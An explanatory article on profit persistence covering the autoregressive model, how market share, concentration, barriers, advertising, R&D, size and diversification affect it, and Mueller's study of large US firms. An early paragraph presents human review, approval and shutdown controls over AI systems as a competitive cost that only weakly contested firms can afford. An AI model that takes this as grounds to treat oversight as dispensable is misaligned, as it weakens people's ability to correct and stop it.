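# Industry and firm characteristics that predict slow profit convergence

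## What slow profit convergence is and how it is measured

Profit convergence is the movement of firms' profit rates towards a common level. In the textbook account of competition, a firm with unusually high profits attracts rivals, who offer similar products at lower prices until its profits return to normal. A firm with unusually low profits loses investors to better markets and either recovers or closes. Many firms complete most of this adjustment within a year or two, but others take much longer or stop partway. Economists have spent nearly fifty years trying to find out what these slower firms have in common.

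Much of that work goes back to the American economist Dennis Mueller. In his 1986 book on the largest US manufacturers, *Profits in the Long Run*, he asked whether some firms stay more profitable than others and, if so, why. Researchers still use the idea. Kitto (2025), in *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, judged how competitive American auditing is by how long abnormal profits last.

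Slow profit convergence also matters for firms that keep people in control of their AI systems. Human review, approval and the power to stop a system add expense, take time or reduce output, and a rival without them avoids these disadvantages. A firm can keep these controls only where competition is weak enough for it to bear the disadvantages.

### The competitive hypothesis

*The Determinants of Persistent Profits* (Mueller, 1983), a report for the US Federal Trade Commission, put the textbook account in testable form as the "competitive environment hypothesis", which says that all profit rates eventually converge on a single competitive level, apart from differences in risk. The hypothesis assumes that when an industry has enough firms, they have a reason to undercut each other, which keeps price close to cost. It also assumes that if there are too few firms for this to happen, the resulting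 profits attract new ones unless something prevents entry. Because new shocks arrive every year, the hypothesis does not require all profit rates to be equal at any one date, only that the gaps between them be temporary.

The threat of entry or imitation can affect profits even if neither happens. For example, a firm that fears a rival may cut its prices first. Geroski and Jacquemin (1988), in *The Persistence of Profits*, built their model around this fact, which is one reason to track profits and not just count entrants.

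Mueller ran his test on firms, although most earlier work had looked at whole industries. An industry average can completely hide a single firm with persistently high profits. Something must be keeping outsiders out if every firm in an industry earns high profits for decades, but if only one firm does, the explanation is more specific to that firm. It may hold a resource or technology that others are not allowed to use, employ talent for less than it is worth because nobody has bid up the price, or choose not to use its lower costs to take customers from rivals.

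### The standard equation

The usual test fits one short equation to each firm's yearly profits:

profit(t) = α + λ · profit(t−1) + error

Here profit(t) is the firm's profit rate in year t, measured as a deviation from that year's norm. The constant α is specific to the firm, λ (lambda) relates this year's profit to last year's, and the error term is random variation. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive equation because it uses profit from one year earlier. The theoretical argument for it assumes that entry responds to past profits.

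Suppose the shocks stop. Profit then settles at the level that reproduces itself from one year to the next, the long-run profit rate p*. Setting p* = α + λp* and solving gives

p* = α / (1 − λ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows what λ does:

profit(t) − p* = λ · (profit(t−1) − p*) + error

The parameter λ is the share of the gap between a firm's profit and its own long-run rate that remains after one year. After n years, the remaining share is λⁿ. The half-life, the time in which half the gap disappears, is ln 0.5 / ln λ.

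These formulas hold only if λ lies between −1 and 1, and the half-life formula also requires λ to be above 0. At λ = 1, shocks never fade, so profits follow a random walk and have no level p* to return to. Canarella, Miller and Nourayi (2012), in *Firm Profitability*, ask whether profitability reverts to a mean or follows a random walk. If λ is below 0, profits overshoot, and a good year tends to be followed by a bad one. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, found negative values for 43 of 101 firms in 1970–90 and thought that swings between profit and loss might explain them. She also included up to four earlier years of profits where the data supported this, and summed their coefficients to get λ. With more than one lag, the half-life formula is only an approximation.

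### Slow convergence and incomplete convergence

Writers use "persistence" for two different things. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2008), in *Explaining the persistence of profits*, call λ short-run persistence and p* long-run persistence. A high λ means that the firm converges slowly to its long-run profit rate, p*. If p* differs from the competitive level, convergence to that level is incomplete, however quickly the firm reaches p*.

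For example, a firm that earns 16 percent on its assets when the norm is 6 percent has an excess profit of 10 percentage points. The table shows how this excess changes over time under three settings, assuming no further shocks.

| Year | λ = 0.5, p* = 0 | λ = 0.8, p* = 0 | λ = 0.5, p* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
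| 4 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

The half-life is 1.0 year with λ = 0.5 and 3.1 years with λ = 0.8. If assets stay constant, the total excess profit over all years is 20% of one year's assets in the fast case and 50% in the slow one. The firm in the last column converges as fast as the firm in the first, but it permanently keeps an excess of 4 points, and from the fourth year on it earns more than the slow converger.

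By the same arithmetic, a firm that starts 10 points below the norm with λ = 0.8 is still about 5 points below it after three years. A high λ therefore prolongs a firm's position, whether good or bad, and is not an advantage in itself. Gschwandtner and Hauser (2013), in the discussion-paper version of *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns*, follow Mueller in considering it crucial to look at λ and p* together.

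The published version of *Profit Persistence and Stock Returns* (Gschwandtner and Hauser, 2016) reports a mean λ of 0.35 across 1,860 US firms, which gives a half-life of about eight months. It also cites work by the finance economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French in which 38 percent of a deviation disappears each year, equivalent to a λ of 0.62 and a half-life of nearly a year and a half. Firm-by-firm estimates are rarely as high as the 0.8 in the example. In the four periods that Gschwandtner studied, only 15 of 418 estimates were above 0.6. However, her samples contained only series that passed as stationary, which by itself would reduce the number of firms with a λ near 1.

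Mueller's 1983 report needs a separate warning, because the equation there is a different one:

profit(t) = α + β/t

β/t approaches zero over time, so this α is the long-run rate and corresponds to p*, not to the α of the autoregressive equation. β is the size of the starting gap, though Mueller read its size as the speed of convergence. For every firm, whatever its β, half the gap is gone by the second year and nine-tenths by the tenth. His 1983 estimates are therefore useful for studying incomplete convergence, but hardly at all for studying differences in speed.

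### Profit, and the norm it departs from

Mueller defined the profit rate as after-tax profit plus interest payments, divided by total assets. He added interest back so that a firm would not look less profitable merely for having borrowed. Gschwandtner had no interest data for the early years and left it out; a check on 1980–99, where she had the data, gave no significantly different results. Both then subtracted a norm for the same year and divided by it, so that a value of 0.2 means a profit rate 20 percent above the norm. (The table above uses plain percentage points, which are easier to follow.)

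The norm is harder to establish. If some firms earn monopoly profits, the average profit rate includes some of those profits, and the competitive rate is lower. Mueller estimated the competitive rate in two ways, putting it about 5 percent and about 23 percent below his sample's mean. Gschwandtner was concerned that a sample of large companies may be much more profitable than the economy as a whole, so she measured her firms against the median of more than 15,500 companies. In either case, a p* of zero means that a firm is as profitable as the typical firm, which may still be more profitable than competition would allow.

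Accounting can also create the appearance of persistent profit, because two firms may value the same kind of asset differently for decades. Mueller acknowledged this problem and tested whether long-run profits correlate with factors that should confer market power, such as a large market share, because accounting differences alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

### The seven characteristics

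The characteristics that researchers have tried fall into those of the firm and those of the industry around it.

| Characteristic | Usual measure | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | The firm's sales as a fraction of its market's sales | Firm |
| Concentration | CR4, the percentage of industry output from the four largest firms | Industry |
| Entry barriers | No direct measure; researchers use stand-ins | Industry |
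| Advertising intensity | Advertising as a share of sales | Firm, or industry average |
| R&D intensity | Research and development spending as a share of sales; sometimes patents relative to sales | Firm, or industry average |
| Firm size | Total assets, often in logarithms, or total sales | Firm |
| Diversification | Spread of sales over industries, or a count of industries | Firm |

Most large firms sell in several markets, so a single figure for market share has to be an average. Mueller weighted each share by the firm's sales in that industry. A firm that makes 80 percent of its sales where it holds 30 percent of the market, and the rest where it holds 5 percent, has an average share of 25 percent. He averaged concentration the same way.

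To measure advertising, Mueller assigned each firm the average advertising intensity of the industries it sold in, and for research he used patents relative to sales. The advertising measure is harder to interpret. An industry may advertise heavily because its product is easy to brand or because its firms are competing for customers, and the measure does not show which. Advertising can also distort the measured profit rate. Firms usually record it as an expense in the year they spend the money, so the value of an established brand is missing from total assets and the profit rate is overstated. Mueller knew of this bias but did not correct for it, because published estimates of how fast advertising loses its effect ranged from 5 to 100 percent a year.

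He measured diversification by squaring the share of a firm's sales in each industry and adding up the squares. A firm in one industry scores 1, and a firm spread evenly over four scores 0.25. Since a lower score means more diversification, a negative coefficient on this index indicates a positive association between diversification and the outcome.

### Share, concentration, barriers and size

Several of these are easy to confuse, and a study with data on one sometimes attributes another's effects to it.

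Market share is measured for each firm, while concentration is measured for the industry as a whole. Suppose the four largest firms in an industry hold 50, 20, 10 and 5 percent of sales. Their combined share, CR4, is 85 percent and is the same for every firm in the industry, but the leader's market share is ten times that of the fourth firm. Market share and concentration still tend to rise together across firms, with a correlation of 0.72 in Mueller's sample. If a regression leaves out market share, the estimated effect of concentration will therefore include part of the effect of market share.

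Concentration is also no proof of an entry barrier. It measures how output is divided among existing firms, not how hard it is for new ones to enter. A market shared by four companies can be easy to enter, while a licensing rule can protect hundreds of small taxi owners from new competitors. In 1956, the economist Joe Bain identified the main barriers as the cost of capital, economies of scale, product differentiation, and control of key patents or raw materials. These are hard to measure. Mueller asked what units one would use for control over a raw material, and pointed out that two barriers may work together in one industry but not in another. He instead used the fraction of a firm's sales in each industry as a variable, so that if belonging to an industry raises profits, the effect can be detected whatever the barrier is.

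Firm size is an absolute measure, while market share is relative to the industry. A company with $50 billion of sales in a trillion-dollar market has a 5 percent share, while a company with $50 million may hold 70 percent of a niche. Poor data can blur this distinction. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner calculated market share by dividing a firm's sales by those of its industry. The average was 62 percent, although the four largest firms together supplied on average only 42 percent of industry output. They acknowledge that this is likely because a diversified firm's sales in other industries are counted in the numerator but not the denominator. Their market share variable therefore partly measures diversification.

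## What theory predicts for each characteristic

The standard equation relates this year's profit to last year's without explaining why the two should be connected. In *Modeling persistent profitability* (1990), a chapter in a book that Mueller edited, the economist Paul Geroski offered an explanation that starts from the pressure that rivals and potential rivals put on a profitable firm. His argument helps show where in the equation a large market share or heavy advertising should have its effect, and why theory so often gives no clear answer.

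### How entry pressure produces λ

In a simplified version, outsiders look at a firm's profit last year and put more pressure on the firm the further that profit was above p*:

pressure(t) = φ · (profit(t−1) − p*)

Here φ (phi) is the strength of the outsiders' response. Each unit of pressure then lowers profit by γ (gamma):

profit(t) = profit(t−1) − γ · pressure(t) + error

Statistics on new firms do not capture this pressure, because part of it is only a threat. Substituting the first equation into the second removes it:

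profit(t) − p* = (1 − γφ) · (profit(t−1) − p*) + error

This is the standard equation with λ = 1 − γφ. If γ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and the half-life is about 1.4 years. Halving φ to 0.25 raises λ to 0.8 and the half-life to 3.1 years.

A barrier that raises p* increases the firm's profit every year, whereas one that lowers φ or γ helps only a firm that has a windfall, by making the windfall last longer. Without discounting, a windfall of 10 points adds up to 10/(γφ) points, which is 25 when λ is 0.6 and 50 when λ is 0.8.

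Lowering φ and lowering γ have the same effect on λ, but they describe different markets. When φ is low, few rivals enter, whereas when γ is low, many may enter but do little harm. The second situation may well be common. In *Barriers to Entry*, a review of the theory and evidence, Carlton (2005) reports that about 40 percent of the firms in a manufacturing industry were not there five years earlier, but that entrants are typically small. Making entry easier has little effect on λ in such a market. If γ is 0.1, doubling φ from 0.5 to 1 only reduces λ from 0.95 to 0.90.

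The model also has the weakness that it treats high and low profits alike, although an obstacle that keeps rivals out doesn't necessarily slow a struggling firm's recovery. *‘Oscillate Wildly’*, a Bank of England paper, found that high profitability persists more than low profitability in every industry it covered. The same equation can also hold when no firms enter the industry. Wiberg (2009), in *Persistence of Profits and the Systematic Search for Knowledge*, follows Mueller in dividing profit into a competitive return, a permanent firm-specific part and a temporary part, of which a share λ remains each year. The temporary part could be luck, so a low λ is consistent with strong competition but does not prove it.

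### Entry barriers

Bain defined an entry barrier by its result, a price that stays above the competitive level in the long run, so his theory is mainly about p*. The barriers he identified keep the number of firms small, which weakens competition. Carlton objects that the number of firms also depends on how fiercely they compete, so it is not a simple link between barriers and profits.

In 1968, George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that entrants bear and established firms do not. Suppose an established firm spends a million dollars a year on its reputation. If a newcomer could build an equal reputation for the same amount, Stigler saw no reason to expect excess profits. Carlton illustrates an odd consequence of this definition with a government that allows only 100 firms in an industry and sells the licences on an open market. Entry is restricted, but the price of a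 licence rises until its owner earns only a normal return. Such an industry could have a p* of zero in a study of profit rates. If the firms had received their licences free and left them out of their assets, the same industry would look highly profitable.

Theory offers much less on speed. Oxera's *Deconstructing entry barriers* (2006) quotes the economist Richard Schmalensee's complaint that there was "essentially no systematic empirical analysis of factors that slow entry". Carlton thinks speed is more useful to study than the long run, which may be too far away to matter. He emphasises adjustment costs, which a firm incurs when it changes its output, and sunk costs, which it cannot recover if it leaves the market.

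Sunk costs can slow convergence even in a competitive industry, because an outsider who is unsure of future prices has a reason to wait. In Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's model of the copper industry, which Carlton uses as an example, firms would enter when the price rose above $0.88 and leave when it fell to $0.79 if there were no uncertainty. With uncertainty and irreversible investment, they enter only at $1.35 and leave only at $0.55. Copper producers then appear to earn more than the competitive return about 60 percent of the time and less than it about 30 percent of the time, although their expected profits over time are zero. In Geroski's terms, φ is close to zero until profit passes a threshold, so λ can be high even where p* is zero and no firm has an advantage over entrants.

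φ may not be a fixed property of each industry. Geroski's 1995 survey of entry, as quoted in the blog post *The Stylized Facts of Entry* (2007), found that entry differs greatly between industries at any one time, but that these differences do not last long and most of the variation is within industries. A barrier measure that barely changes over twenty years cannot explain much of this variation, though it might still explain differences in the threat of entry. In banking, at least, Goddard, Liu and colleagues found in *The persistence of bank profit* that profits were more persistent in countries with higher entry barriers.

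### Mobility barriers within an industry

Bain's barriers protect every firm in an industry equally, so they can't easily explain why one firm stays more profitable than its direct competitors. Richard Caves and Michael Porter addressed this in 1977 with the idea of mobility barriers, obstacles that stop a firm from moving between groups within its industry. *The Structure within Industries and Companies' Performance* (Porter, 1979) sets out the theory in more detail.

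Porter divides an industry into "strategic groups" of firms that compete in similar ways. One group might advertise branded goods nationally while another makes unadvertised goods that shops sell under their own names. A firm in the second group already has factories and knows the product, but to join the first it would need a national brand, which could cost it almost as much to build as it would cost an outsider. In the computer industry, for example, no firm started making whole computer systems from 1960 to 1973, even though that business was growing rapidly. Many firms did start making only peripherals, the equipment that connects to a computer, in those years.

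Such barriers should raise p* and λ for the firms behind them, but their effect on the industry's average profit is less certain. Firms with different strategies want different prices and different rates of product introduction, and they are slower to notice when a competitor undercuts them, so it is harder for them to keep prices up. Porter expects this problem to be worst when many groups of similar size, with very different strategies, sell to the same customers. An industry can therefore contain a few firms with lasting high profits and still have an ordinary average profit.

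### Concentration

The traditional argument about concentration is that a few large firms can avoid price competition without a formal agreement, because each knows that the others would match a price cut. This raises profits, but if entry is easy, the high prices should attract new firms, and profits should then erode at the usual speed. Concentration slows convergence only if the established firms can also discourage entry.

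Established firms can deter entry by limit pricing, which means keeping the price just low enough to make entry unprofitable. Suppose outsiders stay away as long as the excess profit is no more than 4 points. The established firms could take 10 points now and let the excess shrink with λ = 0.6, for a total of 25 points. Or they could take 4 points every year, which would total more than 25 by the seventh year. A patient firm might choose the second option. Its p* would be positive, but its profits would be lower than its market position allows in the short run. Its λ might even be low, since it would have reason to cut prices after an unexpected windfall, before anyone else reacted.

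Limit pricing works only if outsiders expect the low price to continue after they enter, but an established firm might prefer to accommodate them once they have. Spending money that the firm cannot recover is a more convincing deterrent. Carlton's example is a firm that commits itself to a large output by building a large plant before its rivals do.

Concentration may also shift competition from prices to advertising, new products or service. Firms that have stopped undercutting each other still compete for customers, and what they spend on this can use up the profit from higher prices. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner mention this as an explanation for why some studies, including Mueller's, find that concentration is associated with lower profitability.

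John Sutton's work in the 1990s raised a more basic difficulty, which is that fierce competition can itself cause concentration. Suppose each firm needs a yearly profit of 10 to recover its cost of entry. If a cartel keeps total industry profit at 100 and lets anyone join, the industry can support ten firms. If tougher competition reduces the total to 40, it can support only four. With equal-sized firms, CR4 is 40 percent in the cartel and 100 percent in the more competitive industry, even though the cartel charges more. Firms in both industries just cover their costs, so p* is the same. Concentration alone gives no clear prediction for λ or p*.

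### Market share

Theory gives a stronger reason to expect slow profit convergence when a firm has a large market share. Such a firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and it already has customers whom an entrant would have to win. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (Dessein, Li and Sun, 2026) shows how these two advantages work together.

In their basic model, N new customers arrive each year and divide equally among G firms. Each firm loses a fraction a of its customers every year, earns one unit of revenue from each customer and pays a fixed cost c. An entrant starts with no customers, so it must bear losses while it builds up a base. With a discount rate r, entry stops being worthwhile once the yearly inflow per firm, N/G, falls to c(a + r). A long-established firm has N/(aG) customers by then, and its yearly profit is

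N/(aG) − c = cr/a

If c is 100 and r is 5 percent, this profit is 50 when a tenth of customers leave each year and 10 when half leave. The profit is zero without fixed costs, because a small firm then has no disadvantage. The last firm to enter only breaks even over its lifetime, but in later years it reports a profit that no entrant competes away. If its reported assets exclude the value of its customer base, its measured p* is higher still.

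The same slow build-up should reduce γ, since a new firm takes few customers at first. Dessein and colleagues cite evidence that new manufacturing plants sell about 41 percent as much as otherwise identical established ones, and that demand for their products is still 27 percent lower after a decade.

Economists disagree about why large firms earn more. Harold Demsetz found in 1973 that large firms, but not small ones, were more profitable in concentrated industries. If concentration raised profits by letting every firm charge more, small firms should have benefited too. Demsetz thought the large firms were more efficient or luckier, whereas Porter attributes much of their profit to mobility barriers. λ depends on which explanation is right. Profits from luck should fade at the usual speed, profits from efficiency should last only if other firms cannot copy the methods, and mobility barriers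 should slow convergence.

On the other side, the market leader may be the most attractive firm to imitate, which would raise φ.

### Advertising and R&D

Porter regards spending on advertising and R&D as a way to build mobility barriers. The firm gives up some profit now for later protection that it may not get. If it succeeds, rivals need to spend similar amounts before they can compete, which should raise both p* and λ. *Entry and Long-Term Trends in Industry Performance* offers some support for this prediction about advertising. It found that entry had made many concentrated industries more competitive, and that the main exceptions had relatively high advertising and product differentiation.

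Sutton's theory distinguishes sunk costs that technology imposes, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory, from those that firms choose to raise as part of competition, such as advertising and R&D. Suppose a market doubles in size. If entry still costs 10 million dollars, the market has room for about twice as many firms. But a larger market also makes a better-known brand or a better product more valuable. If firms respond by raising their spending to 20 million dollars each, the market may have room for no more firms than before, and those firms won't necessarily earn more. A comparison of industries would then show heavy advertising and high concentration alongside ordinary profits. Carlton concludes that advertising and R&D should not count as barriers that exist independently of competition.

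Each of these views can be right about different firms in the same industry. When the model of Dessein and colleagues allows firms to pay to improve their products, only those with enough customers find it worthwhile. Early entrants make the improvement and so keep more of their customers. Late entrants may never grow large enough to do the same, and they remain smaller and less profitable.

Wiberg argues that R&D can also sustain profits without any barrier, because a firm can replace old advantages as competitors erode them. Suppose new products add 2 points to a firm's profit rate every year, while the gains from earlier ones fade with λ = 0.6. The profit rate settles 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 points above its level without research. In the standard equation, this appears as a higher p*, even though competitors copy each product as fast as before.

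Wiberg expected slower convergence in R&D-intensive firms, as would happen if patents or secrecy delayed imitation. The estimates would also show slower convergence if one year with a successful product made another more likely. But a competitor's research can make a leading product obsolete almost at once, which would lower λ. Research also succeeds at some firms and fails at others, and both groups have spent money on it. A single coefficient for R&D intensity combines all of these effects.

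### Firm size

A firm may be large because it has performed well for a long time. Size and p* should then rise together, but size would be a result of high profits, not their cause. Size can also reduce costs. *Profit Persistence in the Food Industry* (Gschwandtner and Hirsch, 2011) cites a study of US chicken slaughtering plants in which plants of twice the average size had 8 percent lower unit costs. The paper adds that food regulation in the European Union probably burdens small producers more heavily, and that large producers can bargain better with supermarket chains.

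However, large organisations can become inefficient. The effect of size on λ is even less clear. A large company can survive several years of losses that would close a small one, so its low profits may last longer. That would raise λ without giving the company any advantage.

### Diversification

A diversified firm's profit rate is an average over its businesses. If half its assets earn 10 points above the norm and half earn the norm, the firm earns 5 points above it. Averaging therefore moves both positive and negative values of p* towards zero. Mueller found that mergers have this effect. Most studies also find that diversified firms are less profitable, which averaging alone does not explain.

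Averaging across a firm's businesses does not change λ if they all converge at the same speed. If their speeds differ, the slower ones increasingly determine the firm's λ. For example, a firm might have two equal divisions, both 10 points above the norm with a p* of zero, where one has a λ of 0.2 and the other 0.8.

| Year | Fast division | Slow division | Whole firm | Share of the firm's gap left from the year before |
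|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.76 |

The firm loses half its excess profit in the first year, but by the third year it is converging almost as slowly as its slower division. A firm's management can raise or lower λ. It may use profits from one division to keep a failing one open, which delays recovery, or quickly move money to where returns are better.

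When a company diversifies into an industry, it also affects the firms already there. According to Carlton, entrants with experience in a related industry are about three times as large as those without it, and they survive longer. An industry that attracts such entrants should have a higher γ, and its established firms should lose excess profits sooner.

### Predicted signs

A plus sign means theory predicts a higher λ or p* when the characteristic is higher, and a minus sign means it predicts a lower one. A question mark means the arguments conflict, and a sign next to it shows which direction they favor overall.

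| Characteristic | λ | p* | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | + ? | + | Luck fades at the usual speed; the leader may attract imitation |
| Concentration | ? | ? | Limit pricing, non-price competition, and tough competition as a cause of concentration |
| Entry and mobility barriers | + | + | The price of a licence can absorb the profit; sunk costs can raise λ alone |
| Advertising intensity | + ? | ? | Advertising may protect profits or use them up |
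| R&D intensity | ? | + ? | Patents slow imitation, but rivals' research can destroy a lead |
| Firm size | ? | ? | Size may reflect past success, lower costs or inefficiency |
| Diversification | ? | − for firms above the norm; ? for those below | Averaging moves p* towards zero; the effect on λ depends on the mix of businesses |

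## Mueller's study of the 1,000 largest US companies of 1950

In 1977, Mueller studied 472 large American corporations and projected that those with high profits in 1949 would stay more profitable than average indefinitely. Many of these firms seemed to dominate their markets, but he had checked this only casually. His 1983 report for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the forerunner of *Profits in the Long Run*, added data on market shares and tested all seven characteristics on one set of firms. The report mainly explains p* rather than λ.

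### Market shares by product

The FTC collected the 1950 sales of the 1,000 largest manufacturers, broken down by detailed census product class, and repeated the survey for 1972. Mueller called the 1950 figures the most detailed breakdown of company sales ever published for a large sample. They lack data on companies that made large amounts of armaments, because the War Department withheld it.

Mueller divided manufacturing into 775 industries, compared with 143 in the next broader classification. This detail matters because a market share means little unless the products in the market compete with each other. The 1972 census, for instance, separates vaccines from diagnostic substances, and a firm that leads in one may sell none of the other. The average market share in Mueller's data was 9.8 percent in 1950 and 8.5 percent in 1972, which is much more believable than Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner's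 average of 62 percent. He also had concentration figures for the same narrow industries, so he could estimate the effects of share and concentration separately, which most earlier studies could not do.

For his regressions, he projected each firm's share into the future from its values in 1950 and 1972:

projected share = (23 · share in 1972 − share in 1950) / 22

A firm whose market share fell from 10 to 8 percent has a projected share of 7.9 percent, so the projected share is almost the same as the 1972 share. The 1972 share comes from the end of the period over which Mueller measured profits, so a large share may be the result of twenty years of profitability rather than the cause.

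### The companies that disappeared

Only 583 of the 1,000 companies were still independent in 1972, and the largest were much more likely to survive.

| Rank in 1950 | Companies | Survived to 1972 | Bought by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 200 | 84.0% | 15.5% |
| 201–500 | 299 | 61.2% | 36.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 501 | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 58.3% | 38.4% |

Other firms bought 384 of the missing companies, 19 went into liquidation, and Mueller could not trace the remaining 14. Only survivors could enter his profit sample because he needed profits for every year from 1950 to 1972. He added other large firms with complete records to bring the sample to 602. Of these, 553 had the market share data he needed for most of his regressions.

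This selection could bias the results in either direction, because a buyer may want a failing company for its factories or a thriving one for its profits. Mueller warned that his findings might not apply to the full 1,000 and that the other companies needed a separate study. Gschwandtner later compared 85 surviving US companies with 72 that had disappeared, and found that those that had disappeared behaved more competitively but that profits persisted in both groups.

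Mueller also thought that mergers made profits look less persistent than they were. If the price a buyer pays reflects the target's future monopoly profits, the buyer records those profits as part of its assets, and its profit rate afterwards looks ordinary.

### Fast movement to unequal levels

Mueller's equation for the profits of firm i in year t, with 1950 as year 1, is

π(i,t) = α(i) + β(i)/t + μ(i,t)

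Here π is the profit rate, μ is random variation, and α and β are again the long-run rate (p*) and the starting gap. Mueller ranked the 602 firms by their average profits in 1950–52 and divided them into six groups of about 100. The figures below are percentages of the sample's average profit rate.

| Group, by profit in 1950–52 | Average long-run rate (α) | Average starting gap (β) |
|---|---|---|
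| Highest | +32.1 | +45.5 |
| Second | +9.3 | +21.8 |
| Third | −1.8 | +8.6 |
| Fourth | −5.3 | −9.4 |
| Fifth | −12.2 | −20.2 |
| Lowest | −22.8 | −44.8 |

On these estimates, the top group's profits were 78 percent above average in 1950, 55 percent above in 1951 and 34 percent above in 1972. Mueller concluded that convergence was fairly rapid but incomplete. The speed is built into the equation, but nothing in it forces the groups to settle at different levels, so the incompleteness is a real finding. Profits tended to move further above average at a third of the firms in the top group, and further below it at 17 of the 100 firms in the bottom group.

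To allow for more complicated histories, Mueller also tried adding terms in 1/t² and 1/t³, which let profits change direction once or twice before they settle. The simple equation fitted best for 243 firms, the version with 1/t² for 118 and the version with 1/t³ for 241. This gave him two estimates of p* for each firm, one from the simple equation and one from whichever version fitted best.

In the rest of the report, Mueller tries to explain these estimates of p*, not the βs. A positive coefficient on market share therefore means that firms with large shares settle at higher profits, not that they converge more slowly. The distinction matters because Crespo-Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, who later studied persistence itself, found that concentration raises it and market share lowers it. Both signs are the opposite of those in Mueller's main results.

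Market positions persisted, as profits did. Among 425 firms with data for both years, the correlation between market share in 1950 and in 1972 was 0.66. Of the 350 industries whose leading firms Mueller could compare across the two years, 142 had the same leader in both. In another 125, neither of the top two firms from 1950 was still in the top two in 1972. Leadership was more stable in large and concentrated industries and less stable in fast-growing ones. It had no significant relationship with advertising or patents. One explanation he considered is that advertising and patenting keep newcomers out but help existing rivals overtake the leader.

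### Why share and concentration should matter separately

Mueller based his regressions on a standard condition for maximum profit. A firm that sells one more unit pushes down the price of everything it sells, and it expands until this loss cancels the gain from the extra sale. At that point,

(price − marginal cost) / price = M · θ / η

M is the firm's market share and η (eta) measures how strongly demand responds to price. θ (theta), which Mueller called the degree of cooperation, is the change in the whole industry's output when the firm changes its own output by one unit. If rivals fully offset the firm's change, θ and the margin are both 0. If they don't react, θ is 1. If N equal firms all change output by the same amount, as in a perfect cartel, θ is N. For example, a firm with a 20 percent share and an η of 2 has a margin of 10 percent when θ is 1 and 20 percent when θ is 2.

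The theories disagree about what makes θ large. If firms collude more easily when there are few of them, θ rises with concentration, and CR4 should have a positive coefficient. In Mueller's alternative, firms know little about changes in demand, so they watch each other for clues. Smaller firms follow a large firm's decisions, which are easier to see and may reflect better information, so θ rises with a firm's own market share.

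He tested both ideas on p*. Economists had usually explained profits in a single year or period, and Yale Brozen had objected that such profits might be temporary. In *Profitability and market structure*, a chapter of the later book, Mueller (1986) says that long-run projections should avoid much of this criticism.

### The results for share and concentration

The table shows the main coefficients, with t-values in parentheses. A t-value is the size of a coefficient relative to its standard error, and values above about 2 are significant at the 5 percent level. Every regression also includes the firm's profit rate in 1950–52 and gives more weight to firms whose p* Mueller could estimate precisely.

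| Variables in the regression | CR4, simple p* | Share, simple p* | CR4, best-fit p* | Share, best-fit p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR4 without share | 0.080 (2.3) | – | 0.054 (1.0) | – |
| Share without CR4 | – | 0.715 (7.3) | – | 1.043 (7.1) |
| Both | −0.224 (4.5) | 1.190 (8.3) | −0.419 (5.8) | 1.88 (9.2) |

When the regression includes both market share and concentration, an extra 10 percentage points of market share is associated with a p* that is higher by 12 to 19 percent of the average profit rate. If the average firm earns 8 percent on its assets, that is 1.0 to 1.5 points. An extra 10 points of concentration is associated with a p* that is lower by 2 to 4 percent of the average rate. Concentration has a positive coefficient when market share is left out because the two are correlated.

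Initial profit has a coefficient of 0.55 for the simple p* and 0.31 for the best-fit one. A firm that earned double the average in 1950–52 would keep about a third to a half of that excess indefinitely, apart from any effect of its market share or its industry's concentration. Among firms that started with equal profits, those with larger market shares ended up with higher profits. This is the study's closest evidence on which firms' profits competition erodes, but it uses market shares from the end of the period.

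In the model, a negative coefficient on concentration means that θ falls as concentration rises, so large firms facing each other compete harder. Mueller found this implausible for competition in prices and output, and suggested that these firms compete through advertising and research. In that case, a firm gains from having a large share itself but suffers if several of its rivals are large too. This fits the economist John Kwoka's earlier argument that a big third firm breaks up cooperation between the two leaders. When Mueller used the third firm's share as a variable, the results were almost the same as with CR4, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.93.

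The evidence on concentration is weaker than the evidence on market share. In a footnote, Mueller reported the regression without the weights or his correction for correlated errors. The coefficient on concentration was then +0.063 with a t-value of 0.5, while market share had a t-value of 7.2. The negative coefficient on concentration also lost its significance when he controlled for how closely a company's shares follow the stock market. He attributed this to a high correlation between concentration and the control variable, which he thought was a coincidence. If concentration lowers profits by encouraging wasteful advertising, its effect should also depend on how much the industry advertises, but the product of concentration and advertising was not significant.

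### Size, diversification, growth, capital and risk

Mueller next added other firm characteristics to the regression with initial profit, market share and concentration. None of them changed the result for market share much.

| Characteristic | Simple p* | Best-fit p* |
|---|---|---|
| Size, per $1 billion of 1972 sales | −0.009 (1.8) | −0.014 (2.0) |
| Diversification index (lower means more diversified) | −0.026 (0.7) | −0.103 (1.8) |
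| Growth of sales, 1950–72 | Positive (1.7) | Positive (0.6) |
| Sales divided by assets | −0.028 (0.3) | 0.160 (1.5) |
| Stock-market beta | −0.141 (4.6) | −0.150 (3.3) |
| Variability of profits | −0.452 (2.5) | 0.259 (0.9) |

Each extra billion dollars of sales was associated with a p* lower by about 1 percent of the average profit rate. Mueller suspected that large organisations are somewhat inefficient. More diversified firms were slightly more profitable, but the effect was not significant at the 5 percent level. If the effect is real, the profit rate of a firm spread evenly over four industries would exceed that of a single-industry firm by about 8 percent of the average rate. Neither size nor diversification was significant once he also controlled for advertising and industry membership.

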